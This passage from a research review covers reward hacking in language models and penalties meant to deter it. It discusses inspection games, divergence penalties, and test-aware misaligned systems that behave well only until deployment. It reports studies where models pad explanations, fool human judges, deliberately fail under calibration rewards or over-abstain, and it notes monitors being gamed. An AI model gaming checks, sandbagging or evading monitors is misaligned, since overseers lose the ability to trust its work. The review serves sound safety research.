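Bauer shows that even when the promise could separate the two types of firm, both may offer none if clients would take an unexpected promise as a sign that the firm is a mimic. The model comes from a recent single-author preprint, and its numbers are not estimates from real markets.

Foster and Young's escrow deposit fails to separate skilled managers from mimics because it lacks single crossing. A skilled manager is more likely than a mimic to collect the fee, but the deposit costs him more by the same factor. Whitmeyer and Zhang's forecasting contract does better because an expert can lower his chance of paying the penalty.

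### When the auditor is also learning

A fixed verifier catches fakes at the same rate however large the penalty is. The rate may depend on the penalty if a second trained model decides which answers to check. Agarwal and colleagues study a *solver*, which produces answers, and an *auditor*, which decides whether to send each one for a check that uses more resources.

In the simplest version, the check is always right. Let h be the probability that the solver behaves well, for example by abstaining when it has no solution. Let m be the probability that the auditor orders a check. Behaving badly gains the solver Ω, but costs it L if the auditor checks. Bad behaviour therefore gains Ω − mL on average, and good behaviour pays if

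m > Ω/L,

which is Becker's rule again.

The auditor earns c for catching a bad answer and loses w for checking a good one. Each check also costs k. A check is therefore worth

(1 − h)c − hw − k

on average, and checking pays if

h < (c − k)/(c + w).

Provided that L is greater than Ω, and c greater than k, no fixed pair of choices is stable. If the solver always behaves well, checks are a waste and the auditor stops ordering them. Bad behaviour then pays, so the solver turns to it. This makes checking worthwhile again, and the solver goes back to good behaviour. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which neither side gains by changing, and it occurs when

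h = (c − k)/(c + w) and m = Ω/L.

The solver's penalty, L, affects only how often the auditor checks. With invented values of Ω = 1, c = 10, w = 2 and k = 1, the solver behaves well 75% of the time whatever the penalty:

| Cost to the solver of being caught, L | Answers checked | Good behaviour | Bad answers that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 75% | 18.8% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 75% | 21.9% |
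| 16 | 6.25% | 75% | 23.4% |

A harsher penalty doesn't change the solver's behaviour, and it lets more bad answers through unchecked. Increasing the auditor's reward for catching a bad answer does improve the solver's behaviour. Raising that reward from 10 to 20 increases good behaviour to about 86%.

Economists and political scientists call this result the paradox of penalties, after work by George Tsebelis around 1990, and Agarwal and colleagues do not claim it as their own. In laboratory experiments, harsher punishment reduces inspection, as predicted, but people also offend less, which is contrary to the prediction. Trained models may also depart from the prediction, because learning in such games can cycle without settling. Agarwal and colleagues therefore use a separate program to keep adjusting both models' rewards during training, so that the solver stays well behaved without constant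 checks.

The same equations suggest that weak policies are hardest to deter when they are rare, if one auditor faces both weak and strong policies and can't tell them apart. Suppose a weak policy gains 1 by faking, while a strong one gains only 0.25 because it can often earn the reward honestly. Let L be 4. If half of the answers come from each policy, the auditor checks 25% of them, the strong policy never fakes, and the weak one fakes half the time. If 90% of the answers come from strong policies, checking 25% would catch few fakes, so the auditor checks only 6.25%. The weak policy then fakes every time, and the strong one fakes about a sixth of the time.

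The paradox arises because the auditor can stop checking. Agarwal and colleagues propose sending a judge every answer the auditor flags, plus a random selection of the others that neither model can predict. The auditor is also penalized when this random review exposes an error that the auditor missed. If the judge is always right, randomly reviewing a share above Ω/L is enough to deter the solver, whatever the auditor does. A harsher penalty now helps, because doubling L halves the share that needs review.

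An unreliable judge weakens this protection. If the judge marks some good answers as bad, and the auditor flags good answers more often than bad ones, the penalty may mostly punish good behaviour. Random review then exposes some errors but might not deter them.

### Penalties for leaving familiar behaviour

A designer can also penalise a policy for moving away from a *reference policy*, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The designer can apply this penalty without judging whether an answer is fake. The penalty relies on the proxy being more trustworthy for behaviour the designer has already seen.

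Laidlaw (2025), in the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, builds a definition on this idea. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy then produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. Unlike the definition that Skalse and colleagues use, this one doesn't count small reversals between policies that training would never reach. But it would also miss a pure mimic, which learns to fake the tasks it can't solve and still solves as many as before, because its true reward hasn't fallen.

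The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response, it takes the new probability times the logarithm of the ratio of new to old, and adds these up. Laidlaw argues for the *chi-squared divergence* instead, which adds up the new probability squared divided by the old and subtracts 1. The difference matters most for behaviour that used to be rare. Suppose a policy has two possible responses, and training raises one of them to 50%:

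| Response that rises to 50% | Share under the reference policy | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct method | 20% | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Fake | 1% | 1.61 | 24.3 |
| Rarer fake | 0.1% | 2.76 | 249 |

Making the fake ten times rarer at the start adds a little over 1 to its KL penalty but multiplies its chi-squared penalty by ten.

The chi-squared divergence also limits how much a flawed proxy's average error can rise. By a standard inequality, the rise is at most σ times the square root of the divergence, where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy's errors on the reference policy's behaviour. In the example of the 1% fake, suppose the proxy overrates each fake by 1 and makes no other errors. Then σ is about 0.0995, and the limit is 0.0995 × √24.3, or 0.49, which is exactly how much the average error rises when fakes go from 1% to 50%. A cap on KL gives no such guarantee if the proxy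 can be very wrong about rare behaviour. Like the chi-squared limit, Laidlaw's theorem gives a guarantee that depends on the distance from the reference policy. The true reward improves by at least the improvement in the proxy minus a term for that distance.

Laidlaw also recommends measuring the distance between *occupancy measures*, which describe how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there, instead of comparing only the policies' choices in each situation. Suppose a coding agent departs from the reference policy at one step by opening the file of hidden tests, then makes the same choices the reference policy would have made with that file open. Comparing choices shows only one difference. Comparing occupancy measures also shows a difference at nearly every later step, because the reference policy almost never has the file open.

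These penalties separate weak policies from strong ones only if fakes are rarer than real solutions under the reference policy. This is likely for a strong policy, which already solves many tasks. A weak policy may have to learn a method it has hardly ever used, and the penalty discourages this as much as it discourages an equally rare fake. If the reference policy already fakes often, the penalty does little to discourage further faking.

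### Testing when punishment is impossible

Some designers can't impose a penalty and can only decide whether to deploy a system. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) ask what tests can achieve in that case. The systems they model all have the skill to do the task but differ in their goals. An aligned system shares the designer's preference for the good action. A misaligned system gets R if it takes the bad action after deployment, −1 if it takes the good one, and 0 if the designer doesn't deploy it.

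If the misaligned system can detect when it is being tested, it behaves well until deployment and badly afterwards, so the tests are useless. The designer can prevent this by making the tests look like the real task and erasing the system's memory after each one. The system then can't distinguish a test from the real task, so it must behave well with the same probability, g, in both.

Suppose the designer deploys only a system that passes all N tests. The misaligned system's expected payoff is

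gᴺ × [(1 − g)R − g].

The first factor is its chance of passing, and the second is what it gains if it does. The payoff is highest when

g = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

With R = 1 and one test, the system behaves well, and therefore passes, 25% of the time. With three tests, it behaves well 37.5% of the time and passes all three about 5% of the time. With ten tests, its chance of passing all of them is about 1 in 2,700. The aligned system always passes.

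Sometimes the designer does better by deploying the misaligned system and keeping it mostly well behaved. If R = 9, a single bad action is worth so much to the system that it would accept deployment even if it had to behave well nearly 90% of the time. A designer who gains 1 from a good action and loses 1 from a bad one would then expect to gain almost 0.8. This requires the designer to commit in advance to a rule that tolerates some bad results.

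Chen and colleagues show that screening can still work without such a commitment. If the designer does commit, screening also works when the system gets imperfect clues about whether a task is real. A designer who can't erase memories could choose the number of tests at random, but this helps only with a commitment, because the designer must sometimes deploy an untested system.

Hiding the test does much less against a policy that lacks the skill, because such a policy fakes in both tests and real use, having nothing better to do in either. The model also assumes that the designer can see whether each action in a test was good, which a mimic prevents. Repeated tests can still help if the verifier's errors are independent, but not if the same trick fools it every time. With independent errors, a fake that passes 75% of the time would pass ten tests in a row only about 6% of the time, while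 a policy whose correct solutions are wrongly rejected 5% of the time would do so about 60% of the time.

### When the monitor becomes part of the reward

Auditors, random reviews and distance penalties each add a component to the reward. Training favours whatever scores best on the combination, including policies that fake the capability and get past the new component. On this view, adding monitors only makes the reward more complicated, and a sufficiently thorough search will still find a policy that games it.

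Suppose the designer adds a monitor that catches 80% of the fakes the verifier accepts, but also rejects 5% of the correct solutions it accepts. The acceptance rate of fakes falls from 0.75 to 0.15, and the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to nearly 10%. The penalty window moves from 3–19 to about 0.2–9.3, so even a small penalty deters fakes. But if the policy learns fakes that the monitor never catches, the lower limit returns to 3 while the upper limit stays at 9.3. The designer is then worse off than without the monitor, because the monitor's false alarms remain.

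One reply is that a monitor needn't be perfect. At F = 4, faking no longer raises expected reward once fewer than 80% of fakes pass. This can work as long as even the best fake the policy can find passes less than 80% of the time. The objection is therefore most serious for highly capable policies and very long training runs, where the search for fakes is most thorough.

A designer can also train the monitor on the fakes that the policy produces, so that both improve together. The policy can try as many fakes as the available compute allows and gets a score for each one. But the monitor needs labels that identify the fakes, and in hard cases only people can provide them. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so the monitor may learn more from each human label than the policy learns from each score. Whether this makes up for having fewer labels than scores probably varies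 by task.

The result then depends on whoever settles the hard cases. Agarwal and colleagues' random review works well with an accurate judge, but if that judge were also cheap, a designer could use it as the verifier and would have little need for an auditor. Their scheme is most useful when good judgments are available but too expensive to use on every answer.

Another approach is to give the policy a better alternative to faking. Some tasks are impossible because of a mistake, such as a missing file, and then only a fake submission can earn a reward. Abstaining avoids the penalty but doesn't tell the designer what went wrong. The policy could instead appeal, by pointing to the missing file and stating how likely a judge is to uphold its complaint. If the designer scores that probability with the Brier score, exaggerated complaints lose reward. Never appealing might then be safest, so the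 designer would also have to include some tasks known to be impossible and penalise the policy for not appealing them. Judges also make mistakes, and training would favour any false appeal they reliably uphold.

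## Whether models learn to fake success when the checker is flawed

To find out how much a flawed reward changes a real model's behavior, researchers need a second measure of performance that is better than the reward and isn't used in training.

### Weak tests for short programs

MBPP is a public collection of short Python exercises that developers use to train coding models. Each exercise comes with about three tests. MBPP+, a later project, added about 105 more per exercise. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) uses both sets of tests to study what a model learns when its tests are too weak.

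Zhang used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 250 exercises. Half of the runs rewarded programs that passed the original tests, and the other half rewarded programs that passed the MBPP+ tests, with nothing else changed. Zhang ran each version five times, for 400 steps each, and registered the main comparison before seeing any results. Zhang then used stricter tests to score all the trained models on 292 exercises they had not trained on.

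The weak tests rewarded some wrong programs, but training didn't increase the share of wrong programs among those that passed. Before training, about 15.3% of the programs that passed the weak tests failed the stricter ones. The share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. On the held-out exercises, the models trained on stricter tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher than those trained on weak tests. The upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, well below the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set beforehand for calling the weak tests harmless on average. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points.

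Failing a stricter test doesn't prove that a program is wrong, because some of the stricter tests are faulty. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned the reward but failed the stricter tests, and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. An earlier round of review had put this figure at 69%, and later rounds could only overturn findings that a program was wrong. Roughly 7% of all rewarded programs were therefore confirmed to be wrong.

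The errors that pass the weak tests look like ordinary mistakes. On the exercise with the largest persistent group of them, all 55 confirmed errors came from different programs, and a search for known hacking tricks found none. Zhang also sampled programs from the models before training and kept those that passed only the weak tests. On nine of the eleven exercises examined, the typical wrong output was at least as common in this sample as after training.

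How GRPO assigns credit helps explain this. Suppose that three of eight programs are correct, one is wrong but accepted, and four are rejected. Each accepted program gets +1 and each rejected one gets −1, so GRPO reinforces the wrong program no more than each correct one. In about 12% of the groups with any accepted program, all the accepted ones were wrong, so GRPO reinforced only wrong programs. But a mistake in one exercise, such as mishandling an empty list, seldom helps with the next, so it probably doesn't spread much.

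Zhang's models collected reward for wrong answers from the first step of training, but they didn't learn to produce more of these answers, although the flaw in the reward remained throughout. The common claim that training will exploit any flaw in a reward is true of these models only if collecting reward for wrong answers counts as exploiting the flaw.

Two other small models gave similar results. The share of wrongly rewarded programs stayed flat in Llama-3.2-1B and fell slightly in deepseek-coder-1.3b. Zhang then trained both for 800 steps and again found no increase, though the Llama runs were too noisy to rule out a rise of about four points. All three models are tiny by current standards, and the first model gained less than 3 points on held-out exercises. A model that learned more from training might also fake success more often.

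### Seven ways to spoil an exact verifier

Arunkumar and colleagues saw faking grow under only some flawed verifiers. In their task, a list of rules determines whether an AI agent may take an action, given ten facts such as the tool it would use and its past violations. A model must explain the decision by citing the facts that settled it. The facts can combine in only 124,416 ways, so a program can check them all and find every smallest set of facts that fixes the decision.

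The true score of an explanation combines precision, the share of cited facts that matter, with recall, the share of a sufficient reason that the explanation covers. Suppose three facts settle a decision and the model cites eight, including those three. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 3/8, so its score is

2 × (3/8 × 1) / (3/8 + 1) = 0.55.

A verifier that checks only whether the cited facts are enough to settle the decision would give it full marks.

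That sufficiency check was one of seven flawed verifiers the researchers built. Of the other six, one measured only recall, and another checked only whether the model stated the right decision. One misread citations at random, one couldn't tell similar facts apart, and one used a list with a rule missing. The last used a language model to read the explanations.

Before training against any of them, the researchers audited each verifier on prepared explanations. Its *selection error* is the chance that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps against each verifier. The model started with a true score of 0.731 on unfamiliar rules. These are the results of the first run with each:

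| Verifier | Selection error | Final true score | Facts cited, early → late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838 | 5.3 → 3.9 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667 | 6.0 → 7.5 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 |
| Decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 |
| Misreads 5% of facts | 0.043 | 0.821 | 4.7 → 3.8 |
| Misreads 30% of facts | 0.308 | 0.641 | 5.1 → 4.5 |
| Confuses similar facts | 0.030 | 0.844 | 6.2 → 4.2 |
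| One rule missing | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875 | 5.0 → 3.3 |
| Language model as judge | 0.090 | 0.865 | 5.3 → 4.2 |

The model learned to fake success only with the sufficiency and recall verifiers, by padding its explanations with irrelevant facts. On unfamiliar rules, the sufficiency verifier gave the padded explanations an average score of 0.940, although their true score had fallen to 0.667. The decision-only verifier accepted nearly everything from the start, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps.

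Heavy random noise in the verifier lowered true performance as much as padding did, but the model wasn't faking. It cited fewer facts than before, and its explanations were better than the noisy verifier's scores suggested. A fall in true performance doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to fake.

Even an exact score can fail to expose padding. When the researchers tested the models on real access policies, the padded model cited nearly every fact and tied for the lowest precision, but it still had the highest combined score because citing everything incurs only a small penalty when most of the facts matter.

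Arunkumar and colleagues also looked for a rule that would predict the damage, meaning the shortfall from a model trained with the exact verifier. They arrived at

damage ≈ β × s × u,

where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps on which the rewards within a group differ. The constant β was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrate them. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.5, the loss would be about 0.18 for an overrating verifier and 0.08 for an underrating one. The researchers' explanation is that an overrating verifier rewards some bad habit that the model can take up, while an underrating one mostly wastes good answers.

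They fitted this rule to 13 finished runs, so its close fit to those runs doesn't count as a prediction. New runs with different software and a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, were a fairer test. The same kinds of failure appeared, and the sufficiency verifier did some damage in all ten runs that used it. But the damage was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. A developer may learn from this kind of audit which failure to expect, but not how severe it will be.

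### Remembering the answers

A model's test scores can rise even when its training rewards have nothing to do with solving the problems. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that improves on public tests after training with random rewards, rewards for format alone, or rewards for wrong answers. Such rewards can hardly teach mathematics, so the training must bring out something the model already has.

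Yan and colleagues argue that training with a flawed checker often brings out memorised answers. They gave the model only part of a test question and checked whether it could complete the question and then answer it. On MATH-500, a public set of mathematics problems, the completions suggested that the model had seen the questions before. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B showed no sign of having memorised them.

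The researchers also tracked *perplexity*, which is low when a model assigns a high probability to a text. During training with incorrect rewards, Qwen's perplexity on the MATH-500 answers fell, but its perplexity on the questions and answers together rose, so it was getting worse at predicting the text that came before the answers. In Llama, both perplexities rose.

Yan and colleagues tried to locate the effect by copying internal activations from the trained model into the original one. Copying activations recovered much of the improvement for layers up to the twentieth, but the amount recovered dropped sharply after that. They also report that they could strengthen or weaken the improvement by scaling the activity of particular neurons in the middle layers. This is better evidence than the perplexity figures alone, because they changed the suspected mechanism and saw the score change.

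Memorization doesn't explain all of the improvement. Scores also rose slightly on LiveMathBench, which the researchers treat as free of leaked questions. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which may mean that training tidied up the format of its answers. Zhang cites another explanation, by Shao and colleagues, in which a bias in how GRPO limits its updates lets random rewards raise scores. Memorization and this bias could both contribute, since the bias might strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, including reciting answers.

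This kind of faking shows up only when the model is tested on new questions. A more accurate answer key wouldn't expose it, because the memorised answers are correct.

### The form of a counterexample

Imitation can teach a model the signs of a skill before it receives any reward. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, removed one condition from each of a set of true theorems to make false statements, which a model then had to disprove. For example, the theorem that every prime number greater than 2 is odd becomes false without the words "greater than 2", and the counterexample is 2. A model that answers 7 meets the remaining condition, that the number is prime, but disproves nothing because 7 is odd.

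The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate 1,000 correct counterexamples. This raised the share of its answers that followed the required format from 45% to 100%. But on 201 new false statements, its success rate rose only from 30% to 35%, which could be chance. The share of answers that met all of a statement's conditions but also satisfied its conclusion, and so didn't disprove it, rose from 1% to 31%.

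Part of that increase came from better formatting, because the original model often failed to produce an answer in a usable format. The imitation also taught the model some mathematics, or at least helped it express what it knew. With eight attempts at each statement, the chance that at least one succeeded rose from 49% to 64%.

The clearer loss was in the model's ability to recognise when there was nothing to disprove. Given 347 true theorems in the format used for training, it recognised 27% as true before the imitation and none afterwards. The same happened in all four runs with Qwen, and another model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 40% to zero. The training examples contained only false statements, so none of them required the model to decline.

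Reinforcement learning then raised the success rate on false statements to about 50% with either of two rewards. The simpler reward gave 1 for a valid counterexample and 0 for a wrong one or for declining. The model trained with it recognised 65% of the true theorems. The other reward gave partial credit for meeting the conditions, so an answer like the 7 could earn 0.35, while declining scored −0.20. The model trained with that reward recognised only 34% of the true theorems.

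Zouak and colleagues blame the partial credit, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the penalty for declining. The penalty also differed between the rewards, which would discourage a model from recognising true theorems even without partial credit.

The verifier seems to have had few flaws to exploit. Each statement had its own program, which tested every condition and the conclusion. One of the researchers checked 101 accepted answers by hand and found that 99 were valid. A checker that looked only at the format would have accepted every answer the model gave after imitation training, although about two-thirds were wrong.

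### Persuading human judges

The 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues used models that are now far out of date, but people did the judging. For the reading questions, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B with reward models that imitated human ratings. They had too few ratings of programs to do the same for code, so they watched how people check it. Because their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded DeepSeek-Coder-7B for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

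Real people then judged the answers from before and after training:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved | All judgments that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general user preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Each judgment had only two possible outcomes, so random guessing would have been more accurate than the evaluators in the first row were after training. They weren't trying less hard, since evaluators of programs spent slightly longer on each program after training (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

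After training, the programming model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators struggled to follow the code and relied more on their own tests, and some of these programs passed all of them. Wrong programs from before training usually failed the first test. On the reading questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often when defending a wrong answer.

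When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness itself, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the change. The programming result is less certain than the others because it comes from only ten evaluators.

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, but a judge that is good at spotting one model's mistakes may miss another's. In an exploratory study, Zhang asked two large models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, to judge programs without running them. DeepSeek rated a correct program above a wrongly accepted one about 89% of the time when a small model had written the programs, but 62% of the time when DeepSeek had written them itself. For MiMo, the figures were 79% and 64%. Each judge did about as badly on the other's programs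 as on its own, so the cause may be that stronger models make less obvious mistakes, although the study couldn't rule out that the judges were biased towards their own work.

### When faking grows

| Experiment | What passes for success | Did training make it more common? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang | A program with an error that the tests miss | No |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | An explanation padded with irrelevant facts | Yes, under two of seven verifiers |
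| Egashira and colleagues | A sum that is roughly right | Yes, until nearly every wrong answer passed |
| Yan and colleagues | A remembered answer | Apparently, on leaked questions |
| Zouak and colleagues | An object that meets the conditions but disproves nothing | Yes, through imitation alone |
| Wen and colleagues | A wrong answer that convinces people | Yes |

Most of the fakes that spread were habits that work on many tasks. A model can pad any explanation, estimate any sum or make any argument sound more consistent. The model that Moya and colleagues trained to replace digits could copy the hint in every prompt. By contrast, each error in Zhang's programs depended on a gap in the tests for one exercise. Memorised answers are also specific to one question, but the habit of recalling an answer instead of working it out can apply to many.

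A habit that works on every problem can spread even if it is rare at first. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen3-1.7B soon learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo3-7B instead filled its answers with repeated English words, which made the language detector misclassify them. Neither trick reduced arithmetic accuracy much, because an answer still had to be correct to earn the reward.

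Rare habits don't always spread. Egashira and colleagues also trained separate models with verifiers that each accepted any answer containing a particular three-token phrase. Initially rare phrases that tended to appear in worse answers usually faded, because correct answers without them also earned the reward and displaced them. Rare phrases that tended to appear in better answers spread along with those answers.

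A fake also has to score higher than the model's other answers for training to favor it. When the decision-only verifier gave nearly every explanation full marks, padding brought no extra reward, and the number of cited facts fell. In Zhang's experiment, a wrong program could score higher than the rejected programs but no higher than the correct ones. If a model already solves most of its tasks, most of the reward goes to correct answers and little to fakes.

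Problem difficulty might explain why Wen and colleagues found more convincing errors after rewarding programs for passing two tests, while Zhang found no increase with about three tests. Wen's model faced competition problems that it seldom solved, and the researchers had picked the tests that its programs passed most easily. But the experiments also used different models and training algorithms, and Wen measured faking by human approval while Zhang used stricter tests. An experiment that varied only the difficulty of the problems would be more informative.

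More skill doesn't always protect against faking. Phi-3.5-mini lost almost nothing under the sufficiency verifier when it started with a true score of 0.672, but it lost 0.087 after further supervised training had raised its starting score to 0.764. The model may have needed to explain decisions fairly well before it could learn which additions would pass.

Longer tasks probably give a model more opportunity to fake success. Zhang cites a study of coding agents (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) in which the gap between passing the available checks and passing better ones grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. MBPP programs are only a few lines long, so the absence of growth there gives little reassurance about a model that writes whole applications.

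## What penalties do to trained models

In most of the experiments where faking grew, a model lost nothing by submitting a wrong answer instead of admitting that it had none. Penalizing wrong answers and letting the model abstain should change that. In theory, the penalty sets a threshold, and the model learns to answer only when the answer's chance of being accepted exceeds it. Models sometimes learn this, but their caution often depends little on the size of the penalty.

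### Learning a threshold

The TruthRL method gives a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%. Reinforced Hesitation uses several penalties but trains a separate model for each, and its paper argues that one model lacks the capacity to learn every level of caution. Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT) trains a single model to adjust its caution to the prompt. Each prompt states a target p, and the penalty for a wrong answer is p/(1 − p), as Kalai and colleagues proposed. The ERT paper reports that the model's error rate hardly changed with the target, and attributes this to noise from training on many targets at once.

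In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) blame GRPO instead. Suppose the model responds to a prompt eight times, with two abstentions and six wrong answers. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 if the confidence target is 50% and 9 if it is 90%. But GRPO standardises the group's scores, which removes this difference, so each abstention gets +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58 in both cases.

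The target affects the normalized rewards only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. In a group with two correct answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, each abstention gets a normalized reward of −0.42 at a target of 10%, +0.30 at 50% and +0.89 at 90%. Such groups were rare when He et al. trained their models, and they became rarer as training went on. ERT still failed when they doubled the group size to 16.

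RLEC, the method He and colleagues propose, subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Because the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, skipping the division can let a few prompts with high targets dominate training. To prevent this, RLEC multiplies all the rewards for a given target p by (1 − p)ᵇ and raises b from 0 to 1 during training. The factor shrinks the rewards for high targets without moving the threshold.

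The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics and reading questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. Multiplying these figures suggests that wrong answers fell from about 26% to 10% of all questions, while correct ones fell from about 55% to 41%. The model therefore learned to follow the target without abstaining on every question, though its accuracy was about nine points below the highest target. ERT and TruthRL, which the researchers also ran, hardly responded to the target. This is expected for TruthRL because its penalty stays fixed during training.

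The theory gives the correct threshold, but training isn't guaranteed to reach it. Setting b to 1 from the start doesn't change the threshold, yet a model trained that way never learned to distinguish the targets. A model trained with b fixed at 0 learned to distinguish them early, but its abstention rate swung sharply.

The penalty also did little where the model couldn't tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of obscure facts, the model was right only about 5% of the time when it had to answer. RLEC made it abstain more often, but the accuracy of its remaining answers fell short of the target by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 for a model trained for correctness alone. He et al. trained each version only once, so small differences between methods may be chance.

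Collapse into abstention does occur. In one trial run, Agarwal and colleagues rewarded a programming model for abstaining, and it ended up abstaining on nearly everything. Before training, the same model gave wrong programs on about 62% of tasks. A model that fails this often may get more reward by always abstaining.

### Paying a model to be wrong

A model can also state its confidence and leave the decision to the user. Damani and colleagues proposed a reward for this, called RLCR, that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared error in the stated confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that a small change to this reward can give a model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose.

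Suppose the designer doubles the weight on the confidence error. A correct answer with confidence c then earns 1 − 2(1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −2c². Take a question that the model has a 30% chance of getting right. If it does its best and honestly states 30%, it earns 0.02 when it is right and −0.18 when it is wrong, so on average it gets

0.3 × 0.02 − 0.7 × 0.18 = −0.12.

If the model writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0, it gets a reward of 0. The nonsense gets a higher reward because the model can predict with certainty that the answer is wrong.

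With a weight of k on the confidence error, an honest best effort receives an average reward of p − kp(1 − p), where p is the chance of being right. Deliberate failure therefore receives a higher reward whenever p is below 1 − 1/k. This threshold is 50% at k = 2. At k = 1, the weight that Damani and colleagues chose, deliberate failure never receives a higher reward. The table also includes a logarithmic reward, which gives 1 + ln c for a correct answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence.

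| Chance of being right | Best effort, k = 1 | Best effort, k = 2 | Best effort, logarithmic | Deliberate failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0 |

Under the logarithmic reward, deliberate failure pays up to a chance of about 65%.

Tan and colleagues prove a test for rewards that are already highest when a model reports its honest confidence. Such a reward is safe if a correct answer with confidence near 0 earns at least as much as a wrong answer with the same confidence. At k = 1 both earn 0, so the reward passes. At k = 2 the correct answer earns −1 and the wrong one earns 0, so the reward fails.

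The safe reward is also closely related to the penalties for abstention. Suppose a model states its confidence c once and then faces every possible target p from 0 to 1. It answers whenever p is at most c, earning 1 − p if it is right and −p if it is wrong. Twice its average score over all the targets equals the RLCR reward, as He and colleagues show. A wrong answer never beats abstaining at any target, so it can't beat abstaining on average. Tan and colleagues prove that the reward stays safe if some targets count more than others. The choice of weights makes a model lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence, which their experiments mostly confirm.

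They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with safe and unsafe rewards. These are its accuracies on reading questions from which the researchers had removed some of the sources:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

As the theory predicts, the logarithmic reward did more damage than k = 2, and both reduced accuracy proportionally more on harder questions. Some of the models' answers were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A user might prefer that to a bad guess, but the models also gave this answer to questions they could have answered correctly. On DeepMath-103K, a set of mathematics problems, both unsafe rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero, although a model trained for correctness alone solved between 39% and 53%.

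The exploit didn't always appear. On the hardest problems in BigMath, another mathematics set, the model trained for correctness was right 32.3% of the time, well within the range where k = 2 rewards giving up. Yet the model trained with k = 2 was still right 31.9% of the time. It may not have tried deliberate failure often enough for training to reinforce it. A safe reward doesn't guarantee good learning either. A model trained with a reward that Tan and colleagues prove safe got only 33% of the easier DeepMath problems right, compared with 53% for the model trained for correctness alone, and an incentive to fail can't explain that gap.

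Giving confidence less weight can make the logarithmic reward nearly harmless. With a weight of about 0.19, deliberate failure increases the expected reward only on questions that the model has almost no chance of answering correctly, and Tan and colleagues found no sign of deliberate failure in training. They suggest limiting stated confidence to between about 0.5% and 99.5% to remove the remaining incentive.

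### When the penalty is only in the prompt

A developer who can't retrain a model can still describe a penalty to it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that they would get 1 point for a correct answer, get 0 for abstaining and lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. At the largest penalty, a model should answer only if it has more than a 99% chance of being right, but the models still answered almost everything. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made no real difference.

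The models had also stated their confidence, so Wang and colleagues could calculate what each model would have scored by following the threshold rule. These are results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The researchers divided each score by the penalty plus 1 to make scores comparable across penalties.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from its own choices | Score from the threshold rule |
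|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
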